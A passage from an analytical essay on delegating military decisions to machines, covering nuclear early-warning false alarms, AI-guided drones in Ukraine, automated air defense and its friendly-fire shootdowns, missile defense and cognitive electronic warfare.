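Peacetime alarms also differ from alarms in a severe crisis, which matter most. Barrett and colleagues cite an account by Blair in which NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. In a severe crisis the intelligence might already be positive, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce that confidence. Officers might even treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack. A machine with a perfect peacetime record would have been tested little under these conditions. The main period of high alert for American forces, during the Cuban missile crisis, lasted 30 days.

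Exercises can supply any number of trials, but a realistic exercise produces the same sensor data as an attack. In November 1979, simulated data entered NORAD's live computer system and looked like a mass raid. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken it for a real attack. Recognizing the error required information from outside the data. A declassified memo published by the National Security Archive describes a similar mistake, in which a station in Australia sent out test data as real because a switch was set wrongly. The test team recognized the mistake, but they already knew a test was in progress.

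Engineers did learn from these alarms. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditors, describes a separate site that NORAD built for testing software. NORAD also changed the messages it used to check its lines, which had been in the same format as an attack warning. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data direct from the sensors before alerting the bomber crews. These changes made false alarms less likely, but they could not show whether the system would recognize an attack. Competition between the superpowers did not select the better arrangements either, because neither side won or lost anything that would have shown whose were better.

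### How drones improve in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the combat feedback that nuclear forces lack. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defense minister, says drones account for more than 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Many drones carry a camera and a small computer that can steer the last part of the flight after jamming cuts the link to the pilot.

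Improving AI for drones starts with combat footage and strike reports. Companies collect video from their own drones in combat, and Ukraine's defense ministry lets some of them train models on selected military data in a protected environment, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). Foreign companies want this data too. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) reports that Fedorov said in May 2026 that partners could train their models on real data from the war, while Ukraine would get autonomous systems sooner. Hale's *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (2026) reports that an American company, Enabled Intelligence, has 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war.

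Engineers then retrain the software or redesign the drone. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small datasets, which run on cheap chips and are quick to update. The next step is fielding. Fitting one target-recognition kit to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month, while soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

The work starts again when the enemy responds. *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that Russian crews have painted vehicles in zebra-like patterns to confuse the software. Russian specialists also took apart a damaged Bumblebee, an American-designed drone with AI guidance, according to a New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. According to CSIS, either side can copy hardware within weeks, but encryption makes software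 much slower to copy.

How long the whole cycle takes depends on what has to change. Updating a model can be quick, but the American company Skydio made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing a new drone. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Varenikova, 2026) reports that Ukraine began using interceptor drones flown by human pilots in August 2025 and by June 2026 had AI-driven systems that had destroyed dozens of Russian drones.

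Ukraine also builds selection into how it supplies its army. Under a points scheme, units submit video of their hits, earn points for those that officials confirm, and spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online market. Successful units get more equipment, and manufacturers find out what experienced crews choose. One weakness of the scheme's data is that units have no incentive to document their misses.

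Across the war as a whole, purchases follow results. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of its total. They did so well that the military wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, according to an estimate in Breaking Defense (2025). *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that by July 2026 AI guidance had spread from short-range drones to fixed-wing ones that attack supply convoys far behind the front.

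Armies at war also adopt technology their enemies have tried. Ukraine experimented from 2022 with drones controlled through a thin fiber-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect, but it struggled to mass-produce them. Russia saw the technology and increased production from November 2024, according to *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026).

### Hit rates with and without onboard guidance

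The published hit rates point in the same direction, though many come from people with a product to sell or a program to defend. CSIS relied on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, officials and manufacturers. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) gives preliminary results from one brigade using a $70 module made by a company called The Fourth Law. The Bumblebee figure in DroneXL (2026) comes from the manufacturer's sales pamphlet. For comparison, The Christian Science Monitor quotes a Ukrainian official who spoke to Reuters in 2024, when AI guidance was still rare.

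| Source | Without onboard guidance | With onboard guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, 2024 | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% (a prediction) |
| CSIS, March 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| One brigade, October 2025 | 20% | 80% |
| Bumblebee pamphlet, January 2026 | Not given | Over 70% |

The gain is probably real but smaller for good pilots. CSIS puts highly skilled operators at 30% to 50% without guidance, so some of the improvement comes from raising weak pilots to a level that strong ones were already closer to. A Ukrainian drone commander quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) disputed the developers' figure of 80% and called his tests "quite inconclusive", because the software locked on only when the target stood out clearly from its background. In November 2025, people in the industry told Reuters reporters Pavlov and Hunder that the software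 often still needed improvement. But a pilot told them that without it he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometers away.

A unit can quickly test such claims itself. If it sends out 20 drones with guidance and 20 without, hit rates of 80% and 20% would give about 16 hits and four hits. If guidance made no difference, a gap that wide would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. Forty flights are enough to answer this question, while the nuclear question needs 60,000 trials, because a large difference in a common outcome is much easier to detect than a very rare failure.

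Not every question about drones can be answered this quickly from combat. A hit rate measures whether the drone reached the target the pilot chose, not whether the pilot should have chosen it. A direct hit on a civilian van looks like a success until somebody identifies the van. The evidence is therefore much stronger for delegating the final approach than for delegating the choice of target.

Ukraine has tried the second kind of delegation at least once. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) summarizes a developer's account of an experiment near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The drones lost contact with their operators when they entered a set area, then searched for and attacked targets by themselves. Afterwards there were destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers in the area. This is some evidence that the drones worked, but without a link nobody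 could see what each one attacked or why. Ukraine has not widely adopted such drones.

### When combat counts against a system

Combat also leads armies to reject or limit machines. Skydio built its X2 drone to American military requirements from the early 2010s, when designers had Iraq and Afghanistan in mind and expected little jamming. Russian forces jammed its fixed radio frequencies, and Skydio's reputation among Ukrainian soldiers suffered. The X2's successor, the X10D, resists jamming and can navigate without GPS, and Skydio has sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine. In the 2003 Iraq war, the Patriot air-defense system shot down friendly aircraft, which led to tighter limits on its use.

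Combat can limit a machine to a smaller job than its designers wanted, as ground robots in Ukraine show. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukrainian units typically have two or three robots for every 30 soldiers and can't risk losing one to rescue another. Units use the robots mainly for specific tasks such as carrying ammunition and evacuating the wounded. Most robots still need a person to steer them at least part of the time. The researchers also found that unreliable communications and software made small teams of people and machines more practical than autonomous swarms.

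Frequent fighting therefore favors delegating decisions to machines where they do measurably better, and it can restore human control where the machines' failures are visible and harm the army itself. Mistakes that mainly harm civilians create much weaker pressure to restore human control, since an army can keep winning while it makes them.

### Simulation as a substitute for war

Better simulation might give a government enough confidence to automate its launch decision even without a nuclear war to learn from. A computer could run 60,000 simulated alarms overnight and millions within a week. Governments already rely on simulation to assess the warheads themselves. The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992 and certified its warheads for decades afterward with the help of computer models and laboratory experiments.

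The warhead models, however, drew on more than a thousand real test explosions. No such record exists for nuclear attacks, so anyone designing a model of one has to guess how the enemy would attack, which sensors would fail and what the leaders would already believe. Suppose that one false alarm in 100 has a cause that the designers left out, and that the machine launches on a tenth of those. It would launch on one false alarm in 1,000, or 20 times the break-even rate, even if it had made no mistakes in a billion simulations. Designers could easily leave out a cause like the chip that turned zeros into twos, which NORAD's engineers could test for only once they knew about it.

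Drone developers also use simulation, but they soon learn of their mistakes from combat at the front. According to Сизов, Peter Kant, the head of Enabled Intelligence, says the main advantage of his company's footage is that it is real and does not come from a controlled environment. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* similarly recommends using AI where the risk is lower because people can check its output against a clear truth and gain experience while mistakes still do little harm. Both conditions hold for predicting when a missile part will wear out, but neither holds for deciding whether to launch the missile.

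Simulation results could still persuade a leader who wanted to be persuaded. Statistical confidence differs from political confidence, and a minister who sees a million successful runs may not ask what the designers left out of the simulation.

### Adopting weapons that nobody has tried

Armed forces in peacetime often buy systems with no combat record because they fear that a rival has something similar or because the technology is in fashion, so a lack of feedback from combat can't guarantee restraint. The Soviet Union, for example, built Perimeter without having fought a nuclear war. A system never used in war could also make threats more believable, which is the effect Schwartz and Horowitz measured.

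Nuclear warning relied on computers untested in war long before the current interest in AI. According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD's main system was conceived in 1968 and came into use in 1979. They complained that the military bought computers for missile warning under the same rules as computers for payroll, so much of the equipment was obsolete before anyone used it. Even armies that can watch another country's war may learn slowly. The Australian Army Research Centre finds that other countries' efforts to draw lessons from Ukraine have not kept pace with the fighting.

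Given this objection, the absence of combat can explain only part of nuclear restraint. It accounts well for the lack of competitive pressure on nuclear powers to automate, since no rival has gained a visible advantage by doing so. It doesn't explain why they resisted automating for other reasons, such as fear and prestige. The small benefit of a faster launch and the enormous harm of an accidental one explain that better.

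Without combat to expose it, a government's bad decision can also persist. A drone that fails at the front loses its buyers within months. Perimeter has apparently been in service for about four decades, and nobody outside Russia, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows how often it would mistake some other disaster for a nuclear attack.

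## Air defense: where machines were allowed to fire decades ago

Machines have been able to fire on their own at incoming missiles since about 1980, which makes air defense the oldest test of whether nuclear restraint extends to other weapons. France's Crotale missile system entered service in 1978, the Soviet AK-630M naval gun in 1979 and the American Phalanx gun in 1980. Modern versions of all three can track and attack a target without an operator's approval. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defense systems of some kind. These states include the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France, all of which leave the decision to launch nuclear weapons to people.

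### From radar contact to firing

Suppose that a missile is flying toward an air base defended by a Patriot battery, the US Army's main system against aircraft and shorter-range ballistic missiles. The engagement has six steps:

1. Detection: the radar picks up an object.
2. Tracking: a computer joins successive radar readings into a track, which gives the object's speed, height and course.
3. Identification: the computer compares the track with stored descriptions of missiles and with the planned routes of friendly and civilian aircraft. A radio signal also asks the object to identify itself, and a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. The crew adds what it knows from elsewhere, such as news of jets returning from a mission, and checks its rules of engagement, the orders on when it may fire.
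4. Ranking: if there are several threats, the computer puts them in order of urgency.
5. Weapon assignment: the computer matches each threat to a launcher and calculates where an interceptor could meet it.
6. Firing: the interceptor leaves the launcher, although the crew can still abort it in flight.

The operating mode determines where a person acts.

| Mode | What the machine does | What a person does |
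|---|---|---|
| Manual | Shows the radar picture and may help with aiming | Chooses the target and fires |
| Semi-automatic | Tracks, identifies and ranks targets | Approves each launch (in the loop) |
| Automatic | Carries out every step, including firing | Watches and can stop the attack (on the loop) |

Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on the system for more than 35 years, criticizes the automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing because it gives operators few chances to influence what the computer does.

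Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, is more flexible. According to *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022), it has four levels of automation, which the commander combines in advance through settings called doctrines. One doctrine might let the ship fire by itself at missiles flying just above the water, while another requires approval for anything that could be an aircraft. Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radar, is a ship's last line of defense. In automatic mode, it searches, tracks and fires by itself within limits set by people.

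The next table shows how little time there is. The automatic systems' response times come from Bode and Watts, the figures for Patriot and the cruiser USS Vincennes from *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), and the flight times from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides (2004).

| Case | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper, Pantsir-S1 and three other close-in systems | About 6 seconds | Detection to firing in automatic mode |
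| Russian S-400 | 9–10 seconds | Detection to firing in automatic mode |
| Patriot crew, Iraq, 2003 | About 1 minute | Deciding whether to fire |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | 4 minutes | First radar contact to the decision to fire |
| Iraqi ballistic missiles | 3–7 minutes | The missile's whole flight |

### Why automation came early

Navies let machines fire largely because a ship has so little time to stop a low-flying missile. Radar cannot detect a missile below the horizon, so an antenna 16 meters above the sea first detects one flying at 4 meters when it is about 25 kilometers away. The missile arrives 82 seconds later if it flies at 300 meters per second, or 31 seconds later at 800. If a gun like Phalanx starts to score hits at 1.5 kilometers, it has five seconds to stop the slower missile and less than two to stop the faster one. An enemy can also fire several missiles at once, and adding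 operators does little to help.

The other conditions made automatic fire easier to accept. Most of the targets are missiles, rockets or shells, so a correct hit kills nobody. The system defends a small area and needs automatic mode only during an attack.

Navies could also see the harm caused by reacting too slowly. In 1967 Egyptian boats armed with Soviet missiles sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat, and the United States developed Phalanx over the following years. In May 1987 the American frigate USS Stark had its Phalanx on standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. The short deadline is the only one of these conditions that also applies to a nuclear launch decision.

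An engineer at the manufacturer told Hawley that the company had instead adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping Soviet nuclear missiles. Safeguard was supposed to fight at the edge of space at the start of a nuclear war, where almost anything approaching would be a warhead and a mistake would hardly matter. Patriot works in crowded lower airspace among friendly aircraft, so the Army's first instructions told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for any other mode, and gained great confidence in it. Automation had spread from a nuclear system to a conventional one without most of the caution.

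### Which errors were whose

#### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was inside Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports of attacks by Iranian speedboats, when Iran Air flight 655 appeared on its radar. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, although crew members had reported that it was descending toward the ship.

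Ding traces part of this mistake to the design. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer, RCA, who had used similar equipment in the Vietnam War, had argued in vain for such an indicator. The computer may also have given the airliner a new track number without alerting anyone, and reassigned the old one to an American plane landing on an aircraft carrier. Anyone who then looked up the old number would have seen an aircraft that was descending.

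A person decided to fire, based on correct data that the machine presented badly. The Navy later funded a long research program on how crews make decisions under stress.

#### Patriot in Iraq

In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew fired in what it believed was self-defense.

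Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, told Parliament that the Tornado's transponder had failed, that the computer's criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and that the rules of engagement were too weak to protect an aircraft in that position. FlightGlobal reports that vital communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf, so newly trained operators worked without their usual links. The Tornado was destroyed because of a wrong identification that people had made likely and that the operators did not question. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the classification and the hit.

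Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before anything fired, but the computers stayed in automatic mode. About ten days later, radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens, and an officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode the system could fire as soon as a launcher was ready, and the first available launcher fired without anyone deciding to shoot. With no missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

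An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thought this unfair because the Army had trained the crews to trust the system, and they had done so. In 1992 he had written a paper warning of trouble with automated air defense, and one of the Army's investigators later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls when Patriot may fire, withdrew the batteries' authority to shoot even in self-defense. Crews now needed Air Force approval for each launch. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight, as Hawley puts it. Similar restrictions still applied in 2017. The Army also added checks to the chain of command and taught crews to question the computer's identifications, but it barely lengthened their training.

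The United States could therefore take a decision back from a machine in the middle of a war when the victims were its own airmen and allies. However, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the batteries, so nobody learned how much the slower procedure would have weakened the defense under attack. The United States imposed the limits even though Patriot had a good record against missiles, which were the targets in the other nine of its 11 engagements. SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, called Patriot's performance against missiles a "substantial success."

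#### Flight 752, the Gettysburg and Kuwait

A rule requiring human approval helps only if crews follow it. On 8 January 2020 a Revolutionary Guards crew near Tehran fired two missiles from a Tor-M1 launcher at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American bases in Iraq hours earlier and expected retaliation, but had left its airspace open to airliners. According to Iran's aviation authority, the crew had moved the launcher without realigning it, so the airliner seemed to come from the wrong direction. The operator needed permission from a command center, could not get through, and fired anyway. Canada and Ukraine considered this account incomplete. In 2023 an Iranian court sentenced the launcher's commander to prison. On Iran's account, the misalignment, the misidentification, the unauthorized launch and the open airspace were all human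 errors.

The US Navy made a mistake similar to the Patriot one in December 2024, when the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigation found a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy also blamed a "lack of forceful backup" aboard the cruiser.

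Early reports of friendly fire can lead people to blame an automated system for what may have been a pilot's decision. On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses," which suggested ground batteries. Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter jet. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* says the jet's pilot may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. All six American crew members survived.

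Binnie (2026) reports in *Iran conflict 2026* that Iranian pilots later claimed their own flight into Kuwait had caused the confusion. In September the public still had no full explanation of the misidentification, according to Valduga (2026) in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*. If the reports about the fighter are right, the incident is evidence about pilots under pressure, not about automatic batteries.

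### Whether air defense has lowered the standard

Bode and Watts argue that decades of using air defense systems have lowered the level of human control that states consider acceptable. They catalogued 28 systems operated by at least 60 states. Of these, 11 are close-in systems, 11 defend a wider area and six defend against ballistic missiles. Where they could, they recorded how fast each system responds, how many targets it can handle at once and how upgrades have changed it. They also studied several shootdowns in detail.

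Bode and Watts found that successive upgrades had moved operators from controlling the weapon to supervising it. Operators now have little to do most of the time but may suddenly have to overrule a fast and complicated machine. Bode and Watts argue that operators have meaningful control only if they understand how the system chooses targets, know what is happening around them, and can question its choice. Operators can rarely do all this in six seconds. Because governments adopted the systems without publicly debating this change, it became an unspoken norm, which now undercuts talks at the United Nations on a treaty about autonomous weapons.

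Some official statements support them. A British minister told Parliament in 2014 that a person had to authorize weapons release even with Phalanx. For a gun that can fire automatically, authorizing release may mean only switching it on. Watts notes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that the US delegation to the UN talks has cited decades of "substantial State practice" with autonomous functions in weapons. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control.

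The Campaign, however, accepted these systems because they attack munitions instead of people, work within tight limits and allow a person to override them. Those reasons suggest a narrower norm than the one Bode and Watts describe, since a government could agree with them and still refuse to let a machine attack soldiers.

The catalogue is also better evidence of what the systems can do than of how crews use them. Much of it comes from manufacturers' advertising and other public material, while the rules of engagement are mostly secret. In his 2023 evidence to Parliament, Watts acknowledged that the operator's role in authorizing a strike generally cannot be verified from such sources. Because the detailed cases are all failures, they cannot show how often automatic systems work as intended, or how often crews without them would have done worse.

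### When a human veto adds errors

Davidovic replies to such criticism that whether a person makes a weapon safer is a factual question, and that sometimes a person doesn't. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an automatic system fires at every missile and, by mistake, at one aircraft in ten. A supervisor stops half of the mistaken shots but also one in 20 of the correct ones.

| Objects approaching | Aircraft the veto saves, on average | Missiles the veto lets through, on average |
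|---|---|---|
| 90 missiles and 10 aircraft | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 missiles and 90 aircraft | 4.5 | 0.5 |

If a missile that gets through kills as many people as a mistaken shot, the same supervisor increases deaths during a heavy attack and reduces them on a quiet day. The MIT slides estimate that failing to launch against a missile could lead to thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would cause fewer than ten. With those figures, the veto would increase deaths in both situations. But an airliner can carry hundreds of people, and most missiles kill far fewer than a thousand.

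Davidovic adds that the veto may be an illusion. Developers test a weapon together with its operators, and when operators wrongly distrust the machine, the developers change the display until the operators agree with it. By the time the weapon enters service, the operator's role may be mainly to approve its choices.

Hawley knows the failures of automation well, but he still thinks that defending against a mass ballistic missile attack requires automation. Operators who distrust the system too much could be overwhelmed. He also thinks people are very poor at supervising machines, a job an American general described to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley calls the present state of technology a "dangerous middle ground," in which machines still need people to step in but people can't do so reliably.

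The case for automatic fire is strong against missiles, but the worst mistakes involved aircraft with people aboard. A commander might therefore let the machine fire at missiles but require a person to decide whether to fire at aircraft, as Aegis doctrines allow. The 2003 shootdowns show the weakness of this compromise. The computer misidentified the Tornado as a missile, and the F/A-18 was shot down because of a false missile detection, so the rule would have allowed automatic fire in both cases.

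### Shooting down nuclear missiles

Defending a whole country against nuclear missiles is the borderline case, because the defender can respond to a nuclear attack with non-nuclear weapons. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile shield for the United States, since named Golden Dome. The plans include interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles shortly after launch, while their engines are still burning.

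That phase lasts only about three to five minutes. Suppose the engines burn for 180 seconds, sensors need 45 seconds to confirm the launch and work out the missile's course, and an interceptor needs 120 seconds to reach it. A person would have 15 seconds to decide. Intercepting the missile later, while it coasts through space, leaves many minutes to decide, so the pressure to automate depends heavily on which kind of defense a country builds.

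Delay would also do more harm than it does with a nuclear launch, because a late interceptor cannot save the city. Firing an interceptor by mistake would do far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch, and would usually just waste the interceptor. At worst, it might destroy a crewed spacecraft or a rocket carrying another country's satellite, and a nuclear rival might mistake it for the start of an attack.

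The four proposed causes of nuclear restraint lead to different conclusions about whether a machine should decide to fire a conventional interceptor at a nuclear attack. The harm from errors is a reason to let the machine decide, since a missed attack would be far worse than most false alarms. The nuclear taboo gives no reason to object, because the interceptor is conventional. Rarity and the lack of combat feedback are reasons to leave the decision to a person, because such an attack may never come and nobody has ever tried to stop a real one.

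States have so far tended to favor machine control in missile defense. According to Hawley, Safeguard's interceptors carried nuclear warheads, yet the computer mostly fought the battle once a human had authorized it to begin. Bode and Watts report that people who worked on India's missile defense have described it as so automated that a person might be needed only to abort an interception. India's 2026 promise that humans would decide on nuclear use does not cover such interceptions.

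American officials have emphasized speed. In 2019 Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then head of the Missile Defense Agency, said that at present speeds there was "no other answer other than to leverage artificial intelligence." Trump's order sets no rule on whether a person must approve an interception. American air and missile defenses have long had to operate under "positive human control." But Hawley writes that nobody has clearly defined the phrase, and that in practice it can mean little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

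The law that required a human decision for the Strategic Defense Initiative is more specific, and it concerned the same kind of interception, soon after launch. But the president could hardly make that decision in 15 seconds. Either an officer already watching the screen would have to make it, or an officer would have to have switched the system to automatic hours earlier, when the crisis began.

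## Electronic warfare: decisions too fast and too small for a person

Decisions in electronic warfare have to be made in less than 15 seconds. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) divides electronic warfare into three parts. Electronic support finds and identifies signals. Electronic attack weakens or blocks the enemy's signals. Electronic protection keeps a force's own signals working, for instance by changing frequency when someone jams the old one.

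In *Cognitive RF Systems*, Haigh (2026) compares the radio spectrum to a cocktail party. A radio receives somebody else's transmission, so a jammer can drown it out with noise, much as a loud guest stops others from talking. A radar detects the echo of its own pulse, so a jammer can also deceive it by recording the pulse and sending back a copy slightly late. Radio waves travel 300 meters in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), and the pulse has to go out and back, so each microsecond of delay makes an aircraft seem 150 meters farther away. By delaying each copy a little more than the last, the jammer can draw the radar's tracking away from the real aircraft.

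### The loop and its timing

Suppose a radar sending 1,000 pulses a second is tracking an aircraft, and the aircraft's jammer responds by running the loop below. The times are illustrative, but Haigh also puts both observation and decision at "milliseconds or faster".

| Step | What the system does | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | Collects 20 pulses and measures their frequency, length and spacing | 20 |
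| Classify | Estimates which kind of radar sent them, and whether it is searching or guiding a missile | 4 |
| Choose | Selects noise, false echoes or another countermeasure | 1 |
| Transmit | Sends the countermeasure | 50 |
| Measure | Checks whether the radar has lost the aircraft and gone back to searching | 20 |
| Adjust | Keeps, changes or drops the countermeasure | 5 |

The jammer's loop takes a tenth of a second. A person needs about a quarter of a second to press a button in response to an expected signal, and longer to choose between buttons. The jammer completes 36,000 loops in an hour, and an officer who spent five seconds approving each one would need 50 hours.

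People still make the slower decisions. Before the flight, they plan the mission and can tell the system which signals to jam and where, and afterwards they study the recordings. During the flight, they may be able to switch the jammer off, but they cannot judge each transmission.

### From stored libraries to learning systems

Older systems compare the measured signal with a stored library of known radars and use the countermeasure listed for the closest match. This worked well when a radar's hardware largely fixed its signal. Software now controls the signal in many radars, so they can switch to one that no library contains.

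Officers on two American jamming aircraft, the EA-6B Prowler and the EA-18G Growler, could sometimes analyze an unknown signal in flight and work out how to jam it, according to The National Interest. Success depended on the individual officer's skill.

Another solution is to update the library faster. In June 2024 Colonel Josh Koslov, who commanded the US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, said that his wing could update more than half of its roughly 70 systems within three hours of learning about a new threat. Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven* reports that F-15 fighters and B-52 bombers had previously received updates every three months. A three-hour update may arrive in time for the next flight, but it does not help a crew that has just encountered a new radar. Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* that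 the Air Force needs to adapt within seconds to minutes to counter the most advanced threats.

Learning systems are meant to do this on board. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran two early programs. The software in the first, Adaptive Radar Countermeasures, was supposed to separate an unknown radar signal from other signals, deduce the threat, create a countermeasure and judge from the radar's behavior whether it had worked, according to DARPA. The second, described in DARPA's *BLADE*, applied the same approach to radio communications. In flight tests it countered new radio threats in "minutes, not months", according to RF Globalnet's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (2016).

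Learning in flight is difficult because the system has very little data. An unfamiliar radar may guide a missile to the aircraft before the system has observed that radar twice. Haigh recommends training a large neural network before the mission, then freezing most of it and retraining only a small final part in flight. This complicates testing because the system changes slightly after takeoff. She wants testers to check how a system learns as well as what it has learned before the mission.

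In 2024 Koslov thought that equipment that could decide and act on its own at the front was "still a few years away". Computers small enough for an aircraft lacked the power to retrain advanced models, and one aircraft might not pick up enough examples of a new signal. By July 2026 two American companies, L3Harris and Shield AI, had made the first live test flight of a system called DiSCO (Singsit, *L3Harris and Shield AI complete first autonomous DiSCO EW drone flight*, 2026). The next month the US Air Force awarded Pacific Defense a 12-month contract for AI-enabled airborne electronic warfare (AirPro News, *USAF Awards AI Electronic Warfare Contract to Pacific Defense*, 2026).

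Companies are also advertising such equipment. The German company Helsing has unveiled an autonomous aircraft for electronic attack, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Electronic attack drone unveiled by Helsing*. The Australian company DroneShield says its new detector can identify drone signals that are not in any catalog, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Radio-frequency counter-drone engine detects uncataloged emissions*. Trials, contracts and company announcements show what armed forces want to buy, but not how well the equipment works against an enemy.

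### Why few people want to approve each signal

American policy treats jamming more leniently than almost any other use of autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but exempts those that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The previous version gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example. Automatic air defenses can also be exempt, but only if an operator supervises them. The exemption that covers jamming does not require supervision, although commanders must still be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

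The reasons are clear from a comparison with nuclear launch.

| | Jamming a radar | Launching a nuclear missile |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of the effect | Usually ends when the jammer stops | Permanent |
| Direct deaths | None | Possibly millions |
| Evidence of success | Often within a second | None from a war between nuclear powers |
| Time to decide | Milliseconds | Minutes |
| Number of decisions | Thousands in one flight | One, if ever |

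Quick feedback makes even an unreliable machine useful because it can try again after a mistake, whereas a nuclear launch allows no second attempt. Suppose the jammer picks the wrong countermeasure 10% of the time, detects the failure, and tries again. If the errors are independent, the chance of three failures in a row is one in 1,000, and the three attempts take 0.3 seconds. The errors are not independent if the radar can defeat every available countermeasure, but a person choosing from the same countermeasures would do no better.

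Jamming contributes to killing. Blinding an air-defense radar lets bombers through, and failing to blind it may get a crew killed. But a person can decide on the bombing raid without approving every jamming pulse that protects it.

At a conference covered in Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial to spectrum*, Haigh complained that many people were too quick to say they would never let AI make decisions in the field. She pointed out that they already rely on the Kalman filter, a decades-old algorithm that estimates quantities such as an aircraft's position from noisy measurements. Some of the resistance may be to the name "AI" rather than to automation.

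All four explanations of nuclear restraint predict delegation here, so electronic warfare can't tell us which of them is right.

### How jamming moves decisions aboard drones

Automation in electronic warfare also creates pressure to automate other weapons. A radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If a drone is 10 kilometers from its pilot and one kilometer from an equally powerful jammer, it receives a signal from the jammer that is 100 times as strong as the pilot's. A drone attacking a defended target is therefore most likely to lose its link near the end of its flight, when the pilot needs it most.

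The farther the jammer reaches, the more the drone must do without its pilot. If jamming starts 500 meters from the target, a drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers the rest in 18 seconds. The pilot can often mark the target before the link fails and leave the software to follow it. If jamming starts five kilometers out, the drone flies alone for three minutes, and the pilot may not have seen the target yet. Software that can only track a marked target is no use if the pilot hasn't marked one, so designers have a reason to let the software select targets itself.

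Ukraine has gone much further with tracking, which it bought in large numbers, than with selection, which it tried in the experiment near Bakhmut.

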